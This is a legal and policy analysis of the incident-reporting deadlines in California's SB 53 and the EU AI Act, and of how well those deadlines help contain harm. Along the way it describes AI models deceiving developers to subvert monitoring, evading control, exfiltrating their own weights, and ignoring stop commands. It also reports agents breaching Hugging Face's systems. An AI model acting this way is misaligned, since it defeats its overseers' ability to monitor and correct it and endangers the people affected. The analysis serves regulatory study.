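# Incident reporting deadlines in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and what they assume about containing harm

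## What incident reports are for and what containment means

Two laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to report serious safety incidents to a public authority. California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The European Union's AI Act requires the providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a body of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice specifies deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports.

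California's law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. California's "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event, three of which involve actual harm, while the EU's "serious incident" is an event that has led to a grave outcome such as a death or the lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Both deadlines start after something has happened, so how useful a report is on the second or fifteenth day depends on what anyone can still do about the harm by then.

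### Correcting harms after they appear

Incident reporting duties are a form of ex post correction, which means dealing with a technology's harms after they appear, by stopping, repairing, compensating and learning, instead of requiring approval beforehand. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have set up a framework to prevent catastrophic harms from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 carries out. The committee describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". The law does impose some duties in advance, since large developers must publish a safety framework and must summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. But no official has to approve the model, and Reason Foundation's *California's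 AI law works by staying narrow* praises the statute for this, as "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, has long defended this approach under the name of permissionless innovation. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, from the Mercatus Center, he defines it as allowing experiments by default unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society; problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, a 2022 essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he argues that engineers find faults by using things. A firm releases a product, sees where it fails, improves the design and lowers the cost. A rule that forbids the trial until the maker has proved the product harmless also prevents the failures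 everyone would have learned from, and this loss is hard to see because nobody can count the products that were never made.

Thierer adds that regulators who write rules in advance restrain dangers that never arrive and overlook harms that nobody foresaw. He also argues that such rules go out of date, citing a 2017 survey by Deloitte consultants that reported that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated. That figure is a reason against writing technical detail into law, but it is not evidence that courts and recalls catch harms sooner. Thierer relies on those remedies, along with class actions, contract law and consumer protection, to deal with the errors themselves.

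The argument works only when people can try again after a mistake. Someone has to notice the harm, it has to stay limited long enough for a correction to matter, and someone has to be able to repair it. An overheating kitchen appliance meets these conditions because the owner smells smoke, the fire damages only one kitchen, an insurer pays for the damage, and the maker changes the wiring.

Thierer accepts a limit of this sort. He would reserve the most extreme advance controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life and limb, and he puts autonomous weapons in that class. In 2022 he thought the vast majority of AI technologies fell outside it, but SB 53 concerns the minority that fall inside. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more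 than a billion dollars of damage, and Thierer's reasons for waiting are weaker for harm on that scale. He still requires critics to prove the risk with a cost-benefit analysis, not just describe a frightening scenario. That is hard to do for a technology whose failures have mostly not happened yet, so the case for advance controls depends heavily on who has the burden of proof while there is little evidence.

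The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* is the classic statement of where trial and error fails. It defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A policy of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is unworkable against such a risk, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". This claim covers only existential risks. Bostrom lists Bhopal, Chernobyl and both world wars, terrible as they were for those they struck, among the kinds of disaster that people have learned to manage by trial and error.

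Most incidents a developer might have to report are worse than a kitchen fire but fall short of human extinction. A death can't be undone, but airlines have become safer by studying crashes. People can learn from a harm they can't repair, as long as there are survivors and the maker can still change the product. To stop a harm in progress, someone also has to find out about it in time.

### Summoning help and teaching

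An incident report can support ex post correction by bringing help while the harm is under way, or by showing government and industry how to avoid the next case. These purposes need different reports, because a request for help has to arrive early and may be partly guesswork, while an account meant to prevent future cases has to be accurate and can take months.

The preamble to the European Union's NIS 2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, distinguishes swift reporting, which helps limit the spread of an incident and lets the affected organisation seek help, from in-depth reporting, which draws lessons for whole sectors. A cloud provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The warning contains only what the authority needs to know about the incident and what the provider needs to get help. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the provider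 must also send a first assessment of severity and impact, and a final report is due a month after that. Member states must ensure that reporting does not divert people from handling the incident.

California's Legislature wanted both benefits too. In SB 53's opening findings, it declared that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor AI's effects after deployment, and that timely reports keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The 24-hour rule is plainly meant to summon help, but the purpose of the 15-day rule is less clear. OES must review the reports, may forward them to other parts of government, and from January 2027 must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised summary each year. These duties mostly serve learning. In July 2025 the bill still required reports to go to the Attorney General, also within 15 days, according to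 Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Legislature later replaced the Attorney General with OES, an emergency office, but kept the 15-day deadline.

The idea came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the Governor's experts published in June 2025. Its chapter on "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, describes a system in which developers must report harmful events and users may report them, so that an agency can collect the reports and look for patterns. The system is modeled on older schemes, namely NASA's confidential aviation safety reports, the register of reactions after vaccination, and the federal portals for cyber incidents. The chapter's main argument resembles Thierer's complaint about foresight, but uses it to support reporting to regulators. If the law defines an incident by the harm that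 results, regulators can learn of new dangers without listing every possible harm in advance. Reporting therefore provides some of the information that ex post correction depends on.

The chapter lists three other benefits of reporting: firms that see a fault early may fix it before it causes a costly accident, government and industry can coordinate their response, and reporting is cheap compared with other regulation because a firm bears a cost only when an incident occurs. In discussing coordination, the experts say relevant information should reach the relevant people quickly. But they set no deadline in hours or days, and they write most about slow work such as standardizing forms, aggregating data and periodically revising the criteria. They acknowledge that firms fail to report even where the law requires it, as the experience with vaccine reactions suggests, and that an agency needs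 staff to read the reports. Federal cyber-incident reporting is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the experts judge that the benefits probably far exceed the cost.

In the law's first year, the emphasis on learning has, if anything, grown. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. It lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California makes at the start of implementation. Triage matters little for an annual summary but a great deal when a report is a call for help, because nobody can respond to a report that sits unread for a week.

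When the purpose of a report is to teach, a 15-day deadline is not much of a problem, and a shorter one could do damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines that implicitly assume a finished analysis of the cause will produce premature and unreliable reports or burden reporters unrealistically. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have an obvious interest in lenient deadlines. Its point still stands, but it supports reporting in stages more than reporting late. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its first report. Under the EU Code, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final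 report within 60 days after that.

If a reporting deadline is meant to summon help, its length should depend on how soon help is needed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both the Californian and the European timelines as tiered by severity, which is an imperfect guide to urgency. A fatal accident that is over needs investigators, who can come next week, but an intrusion spreading between companies' networks needs help today, even if it has hurt nobody. California's 24-hour rule comes closer because it applies to imminent danger, but it covers only the danger of death or serious physical injury.

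### From onset to containment

A harm that runs its full course through the reporting system passes through seven steps.

1. Onset: the harm begins, or the conduct that will cause it does.
2. Detection: someone notices that something is wrong, perhaps without suspecting an AI model.
3. Finding the cause: investigators trace the trouble to a particular model, user or fault.
4. Recognition: the developer concludes that the event meets the trigger, the legal definition that makes it reportable.
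5. Report: the developer notifies the authority.
6. Official action: the authority warns others, sends investigators, or orders a measure if it has the power.
7. Containment: the harm stops continuing or spreading.

Detection can be slow even at a well-equipped company. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers screen a model's inputs and outputs with automatic classifiers, send suspicious exchanges to slower and more thorough checks, and search stored logs at intervals. These methods still miss a lot, and the signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner firms and application developers, none of whom sees all of them. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents. These were problems in running a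 cloud service, not catastrophes, so the figure doesn't measure how often a dangerous event would go undetected. It does show that automated monitoring leaves a large share of incidents for people to find, and those people may be customers or victims.

A reporting deadline sets only the latest time for step 5. The clock starts under SB 53 when the developer discovers the incident, and under the EU Code when the developer becomes aware that the model was involved, which may happen only after investigators have found the cause. A harm can therefore continue for months before the clock starts without anyone missing a deadline. The deadline also doesn't govern what happens after the report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it sets no deadline for the response to succeed.

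The steps need not come in this order either. Suppose an engineer sees a customer's account using a model to probe a bank's servers at noon, and blocks the account five minutes later. The company's lawyers spend a week deciding whether the event is reportable, and the report reaches the authority on the fifteenth day. The company contained the event before deciding it was reportable, and people may still learn a good deal from the late report. In other cases the developer may be the last to know. This can happen when AI agents enter another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they got inside Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

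A report helps to contain a harm only if the harm is still going on when the report arrives and the recipient can do something about it that the developer cannot. For example, officials may be able to warn other likely victims or bring in the police. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. It treats incident reporting as a tool for awareness and oversight, and containment as part of incident response, which the developer's own technical, legal and security teams mostly lead.

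### Containing, repairing and recalling

Sidhu and colleagues list the question of when a single AI incident begins and ends as an open problem. The end is unclear partly because people use the word "end" for different achievements.

Containment stops a harm from continuing or spreading, while repair undoes damage already done. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write to pensioners. The developer can contain the fraud by blocking him, at least until he finds another tool, but this doesn't return the pensioners' money. A hospital that restores deleted records from a backup has repaired the damage, but an intruder who is still in its network may delete them again.

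When a carmaker recalls cars to replace faulty brakes, it removes a cause of future accidents but does not help the people already injured. Recall is one way to contain harm, and it works only if the maker can still reach the product. A developer can recall a model that runs only on its own servers, because it can withdraw or alter the model for every user at once. If the developer has released the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloaded them has a working copy that the developer cannot switch off. Even a complete recall ends only the harms that depend on the model continuing to run. If a model has written self-copying malware and someone has released it, switching off the model does not stop the malware from spreading.

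## California's deadlines under SB 53

SB 53 requires only the frontier developer, the company that trained the model, to report an incident. A hospital, a cloud host or a victim may notice the incident first, and any member of the public may report it to OES. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and are in California's Business and Professions Code, where section 22757.11 defines the terms and section 22757.13 sets the deadlines.

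### Who must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later training by the developer, including fine-tuning, toward the 10^26 operations that make a company a frontier developer. Because the reporting duty starts with training, not release, a company may have to report an accident with a model it has only used internally.

Developers have to report an incident only if it involves one of their frontier models. The law encourages but does not require reports about smaller models, so a company with one frontier model and ten smaller ones does not have to report a death that one of the smaller ones causes.

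Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies have the duty, because SB 53 does not make companies publish how much computing they used on a model. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions each year and to aim for ones that people outside the company can verify.

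The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The requirement to publish a safety framework and the fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The news site CalMatters wrote that the law targets only companies of that size, which is wrong about incident reporting.

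### Four kinds of incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

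A minor injury to one person is enough to meet the injury requirement in the first and third categories. The other conditions are harder to judge. The statute does not define "loss of control", so a developer has to decide for itself whether a model that ignored an instruction was out of control or merely defective.

The second category has a very high bar. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The text does not specify how much harm must occur before the risk has "materialised".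 Since the risk is defined as one of harm on that scale, the natural reading is that more than 50 people must have been killed or seriously injured, or the damage must have exceeded a billion dollars.

Several grave events fall outside this definition. LawAI notes that it leaves out a cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out, however large. It also leaves out deaths that a model causes through separate channels at different times, because they do not arise from a single incident. The statute excludes harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage. No other category covers property. If a model acting alone stole $900 million and hurt nobody, its developer would not have to report the theft unless the model had also deceived the developer. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law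 didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold either.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed, and each of its conditions narrows it. The model must deceive its developer, rather than a customer, in order to get around controls or monitoring. Deception during a test designed to elicit it is excluded, even though the finding is important. The deception must also show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, which the developer judges for its own product. In practice, the developer will mostly discover failed attempts, because successful deception evades the monitoring that would reveal it.

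This leaves little room for near misses. The Governor's experts had noted that governments learn about near misses, among other things, from incident reporting in other fields. A few weeks before the Governor signed the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the reporting system aims to catch potential harms before they grow into catastrophes. Reports in three of the four categories come too late to protect the first victim, but they may protect later ones if an early injury exposes a fault that would have hurt many more people.

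SB 53's separate whistleblower chapter has a wider version of the first category that includes stolen weights leading to property damage. That version helps determine which employees have special protection when they speak up, but it doesn't expand what the company must report.

### The 15-day clock and the 24-hour clock

Under the statute, a developer has 15 days from when it discovers the incident to report it to OES. The committee's summary of the bill counts the 15 days from the incident itself, which can be months earlier if, for example, someone is hurt in March and the developer hears of it in June. The statute does not define discovery. Read literally, it starts the 15 days only when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", which means knowing that a frontier model was involved and that someone was injured as a result. A developer that has seen only strange behaviour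 in its logs could argue that the 15 days have not started.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the 15-day deadline because a company may not know all the facts by then. The objection is weak against SB 53 because the required report is short and the developer can correct it later. The objection is stronger when the cause is still in doubt, because the developer has to explain why the event qualifies, but the literal reading of "discovering" gives the company extra time in those cases.

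The faster deadline applies when a developer finds out that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured. The developer must disclose the incident within 24 hours to "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The statute does not name OES or any other specific agency here, so the developer has to choose one. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the risk. If a company learns of an incident on the first of the month but realises only on the tenth that it poses such a risk, the 24 hours begin on the tenth.

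Imminent danger alone does not start the 24 hours, because the event must already be a "critical safety incident", which means it fits one of the four categories. Three of the categories require harm to have already happened. LawAI likewise concludes that employees can probably complain about a missing 24-hour report only after harm has occurred and more is imminent, except where the incident is one of deception.

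Suppose that on a Monday a developer's safety staff find that a user has used its frontier model to get expert help making a nerve agent. The user's messages name a railway station and the coming Friday. Nobody has accessed or changed the model weights. The model did what its user asked, so no one has lost control of it, and it has not deceived its developer. No harm has resulted from the risk yet. The event therefore fits none of the four categories, and SB 53 does not require the developer to report it, even though the police could still prevent the attack.

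The developer would very likely call the police anyway, and another law might oblige it to. But if the attack kills 60 people, SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovery to inform OES, and the 24-hour rule applies only if more deaths are imminent. If it kills ten, the event may never become reportable, because it falls short of the catastrophic threshold. If the model had instead planned the attack itself and hidden the plan from its developer's monitors, that could count as deception, and the developer would then have to alert an authority within 24 hours, while there was still time to act.

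The committee's analysis illustrates the 24-hour rule with a developer detecting that its model helped develop a bioweapon. The enacted text does not require a report in that case unless the weapon's existence already counts as harm. The legislators who asked for the rule seem to have had in mind a warning that is not required under the final definitions.

Suppose a frontier model directs the forklifts in a warehouse. It fails to stop when the operators command it to, and a forklift breaks a worker's leg. This is a critical safety incident because loss of control caused bodily injury. Forty other warehouses use the same system, and the danger to their workers is imminent, so the rule applies. If the developer discovers this at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it must tell an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

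Whether that call protects anyone depends on who runs the model. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can shut it off within minutes, and the police can do little more. If each warehouse runs its own copy, officials may be able to clear the buildings, but the developer first has to work out whether to call the police, a workplace regulator or both, perhaps in several states. A forklift can injure someone else long before the 24 hours are up. If the first forklift had hit a shelf instead of a worker, SB 53 would have required no report, even with the same fault in every building.

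There is a reasonable case for waiting for an injury. A company and a court can both verify an injury, whereas a developer would have to judge which threats were credible among huge numbers of user messages. A broad duty to report threats could also overwhelm the police with reports of fantasies and jokes. But the 24-hour rule already requires the developer to judge whether death is imminent, and the Legislature could have let that judgement trigger the report without also requiring an injury.

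### Whether the fast report replaces the slow one

Commentators disagree about a developer's duty to OES after it alerts law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the 15-day deadline as "shortened to 24 hours" when there is imminent danger, which implies one report on a faster schedule. CalMatters also describes a single report to the state, due in 15 days or in 24 hours. The Assembly committee, however, wrote that under the bill a developer would still have 15 days to report to OES after alerting law enforcement.

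The statute gives some support to the first reading, because it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the paragraph that contains the 24-hour duty. Lawyers often use that phrase to mean that the second rule overrides the first where they conflict. But these two rules need not conflict, because they have different recipients. A developer can obey both by calling the police on Tuesday and filing with OES the following week. "Subject to" can mean only that a developer may not rely on the 15-day deadline when lives are in danger.

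The law's purpose supports the same reading. OES has to review developers' reports and compile annual summaries from them. If calling the police satisfied the whole duty, the incidents that threatened the most lives could be missing from the state's records, because SB 53 doesn't require the police to pass the information on. The Legislature also directed that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The better view is that the fast report is required in addition to the slow one, and a cautious developer would send both.

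### What the report contains and where it goes

The form that OES provides has to ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The list is adequate for opening a file but thin as a request for help, because it does not include whether the harm is continuing, who else may be in danger, what the developer has done so far or what it needs from the state. It also omits the cause, which is needed to help prevent another incident. A conscientious developer can include all of this in its short statement. Singer and colleagues' study for the Carnegie Endowment says that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law does not prescribe any contents for the 24-hour disclosure,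 which is sensible for an emergency call.

A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, but does not have to. If it reports one injury on the fifteenth day and learns of 30 more on the twentieth, the statute does not clearly require it to correct the number. It might have to file again if the new injuries amount to a separate incident, but the law does not define where one incident ends and another begins. OES can therefore have a report that is badly out of date a week after it was filed.

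Developers and the public file reports through the same secure portal, on OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. OES must review reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public. This discretion may save staff time, but it weakens the only channel through which a victim could alert the state to an incident the developer has not noticed. The statute sets no deadline for reviewing either kind of report.

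OES or the Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list does not include other companies, foreign governments or California's cities and counties. SB 53 therefore has no procedure for warning a hospital that uses the same faulty model, even though the hospital might need the warning most. OES may be able to issue a general alert without sharing the report, but the statute neither requires this nor explains how to do it.

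The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so the public cannot obtain them. The Legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive while an attacker is still active but much less so two years later, and the exemption has no end date. CalMatters points out that the anonymised annual summaries, which begin in January 2027, will not reveal which models were involved either.

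OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal rule then satisfies the state one, even if the federal rule doesn't require a report to OES. This would spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but OES might not receive the report.

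### Penalties and the power to stop a model

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53's section on penalties does not mention them, so the law sets no fine if they fail to do so.

The fine is small for the companies that face it. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as "large". The trade groups still called it excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation. A million-dollar penalty seems too harsh for a late form that harms nobody, though the amount has to reflect the severity of the violation. A company that hides a death to protect a product worth billions might regard the same amount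 as a cost of doing business.

The Attorney General also has to find out that a report is missing. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Whistleblowers are the most promising of these, because employees have legal protection if they tell the authorities that they reasonably believe their company has failed to report an incident. Voluntary reporting appears to be uncommon. According to CalMatters, a Stanford group that includes Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the Governor's expert report, studied 13 AI companies in 2025 and found only three that regularly report incidents.

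SB 53 does not empower OES or any other state body to make a developer switch off, withdraw or alter a model, however alarming the report filed under either deadline. LawAI notes that OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken the law. The act mentions court orders only in cases of retaliation against employees. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction.

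SB 53 offers an indirect substitute for a deadline to contain harm, because a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published framework for responding to incidents. If a company promises to suspend a dangerous model within an hour and leaves it running for a week, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. However, the company can keep its promises vague because it writes the framework itself, and a penalty imposed months later would come too late to stop the model during the incident.

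The act leaves the state's other legal powers intact. The Attorney General has subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November 2026 he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face intrusion, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports. So the state can pursue a developer over an event the developer did not have to report under SB 53. But the lawsuit came four months after the intrusion, too late to contain it. The state's powers may grow, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

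### How the deadlines changed during drafting

The 24-hour rule was a late addition. The version of 8 July 2025 gave developers 15 days to report to the Attorney General, even in an emergency. Before its hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared this with a New York bill, the RAISE Act, which allowed 72 hours. The committee asked whether an effective response needs prompt reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an imminent threat. Senator Wiener agreed to keep the 15-day report to the Attorney General and add a faster report to the police or another suitable authority.

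The committee's draft wording was stricter than the final law. It required developers to disclose an imminent danger "as soon as practicable" and within 24 hours at the latest. The final text keeps only the 24-hour limit, so a developer that could report within ten minutes still complies if it waits until the next morning. The draft also lacked the words "subject to", whose later addition created the doubt about whether one report replaces the other.

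By 5 September, OES had replaced the Attorney General as the recipient of the 15-day report. For urgent reports, the committee wrote in September that the police could respond swiftly in ways that OES might not. The same changes also narrowed the categories. The table compares the July versions with the law the Governor signed on 29 September.

| | Version of 8 July | Committee amendments of 16 July | Enacted law |
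|---|---|---|---|
| 15-day report goes to | Attorney General | Attorney General | OES |
| Fast report | None | As soon as practicable, at most 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or property damage | Death, injury or property damage | Death or injury |
| Deceiving the developer | Reportable outside tests for it | Reportable outside tests for it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
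| Model first crosses the developer's own danger threshold | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Highest penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The change in the row on danger thresholds weakened early warning the most. The July amendments would have required a developer to report when its model first became able, by the developer's own measure, to do something like help build a biological weapon, even if nobody had used that ability. They would also have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model under their control. The final law includes neither requirement. The bill gained an emergency deadline in July, but by September it had lost most of the events that could have triggered that deadline before anyone was hurt.

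The committee says the September changes answered opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Both accounts can be true, and some of the objections were fair. For instance, the trade groups had argued that a developer cannot report what happens when another company modifies its model and runs it on other machines. The enacted law does not exempt modified copies, but the 15-day period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never learns of an injury caused by such a copy does not miss the deadline.

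## The EU deadlines for systemic-risk models

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. It reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The deadlines in days come from the voluntary Code of Practice, not the Act itself.

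The reporting duty began on 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company that released a model in May 2025 may therefore not have to report an incident involving it until August 2027, even if many people use it.

### Which events count

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* sets out in full:

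- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption
- someone breaches obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- property or the environment suffers serious harm

In the EU, a single death is enough to make an incident reportable, whereas California requires the death to result from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophe. Property damage counts too, so a $900 million theft by a model acting alone must also be reported in the EU, though SB 53 would probably leave it out. The EU definition also covers incidents that lead to harm "indirectly", such as when a model gives a nurse the wrong dose and the patient dies because the nurse follows the advice.

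SB 53 is broader than the EU definition in one respect, because it includes a deception category that can apply before anyone is hurt. The Code's systemic-risk chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories have to report near misses only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident that did happen. So the EU rules, like SB 53, don't require a provider to report a user's planned nerve agent attack before it happens.

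### An AI system or a model

The definition covers incidents with an AI *system*, but Article 55 applies to companies that provide *models*. According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot is a system, and the trained network that produces its answers is a model. Read very literally, the definition would mean that a model on its own could never have a serious incident, so its provider would have nothing to report.

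The legislators cannot have intended this. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, in the preamble to the Act, refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital creates no duties, but it helps courts interpret the articles that do. The Commission also says that an AI agent will typically be a system containing a general-purpose model, and that the rules for systems and the rules for models both apply to it. The sensible reading is that an incident with a system is also an incident for the model's provider if the model helped cause it. Under the Code, the test is likewise whether the involvement of the signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

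This reading works for a chatbot or an agent, but how it applies to accidents that happen before anyone has built a system around the model is less clear. The recital's reference to "development" suggests that these accidents can count too, though whether the duty covers unreleased models is disputed. There is little official guidance on these questions. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents deals with high-risk systems and leaves out the duty on model providers, and the Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that the draft was not yet final.

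A practical problem also arises when one company makes the model and another makes the system. If a bank builds a loan adviser on another company's model, the bank will hear customers' complaints first, but the model's provider has to report the incident and may not know about it.

### The Code's four deadlines

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. In Commitment 9 of that chapter, signatories promise to report serious incidents without undue delay and to devote enough resources to doing so. Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the initial report that depends on the kind of harm.

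| Harm to which the model's involvement led | Latest date for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

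Every deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. If an incident fits several rows, the signatory must meet the shortest deadline first. For example, a signatory whose model was involved in a cyberattack that killed a hospital patient has five days to report the breach, even though the deadline for reporting a death is ten. All four deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

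The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is irreversible, which is a demanding test. A power cut that engineers can repair in a day doesn't meet it, and during a longer one, it may be unclear on the second day whether the damage is permanent. The provider may report on a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the disruption, but the Code has no similar rule for a suspicion that the disruption is irreversible. Outside help is most useful while engineers can still restore the service, but a blackout they can reverse would have to fit another category, with a deadline of 5 days if it was a cyberattack, 10 if somebody died and 15 if it seriously damaged property.

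The five-day deadline raises a different problem because cybersecurity breaches are not among the four outcomes in Article 3(49). Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A company whose weights had been stolen, but not yet used to hurt anyone, could therefore argue that no serious incident had occurred. It could add that its model was stolen but did not lead to the theft.

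The argument is weak for a signatory, because the Code expressly lists the exfiltration of weights and directs signatories to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. Losing such a valuable asset might also count as serious harm to property. The argument is stronger for a company that has not signed the Code, since the Act's definition does not mention breaches.

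### When the clock starts

Under the Code, a signatory must report an incident if it establishes a causal relationship between its model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". But the deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's *involvement*, and the Code does not specify whether involvement means that the model was merely in use or that it contributed to the harm.

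The difference can decide whether a report is late. Suppose a power company uses a model to balance its grid, and on Monday the grid fails with permanent damage. The model's provider learns that day that its model was running in the control room. Its engineers don't suspect that the model's instructions caused the failure until Friday, after they compare the logs. If involvement means being in use, the two-day deadline passed on Wednesday, before the provider had any reason to think the event was reportable. If it means contributing to the failure, the provider has until Sunday.

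The second reading makes more sense, because a deadline shouldn't expire before the duty exists, but it gives more time to a provider that investigates slowly. A provider might even claim that it is not "aware" of any involvement while it only suspects it. That would make the words about suspicion pointless, because a suspicion could never start the reporting period.

In doubtful cases, the Code's reporting period should therefore start earlier than California's, because a well-founded suspicion is enough to start the period under the Code but not, on a literal reading, under SB 53.

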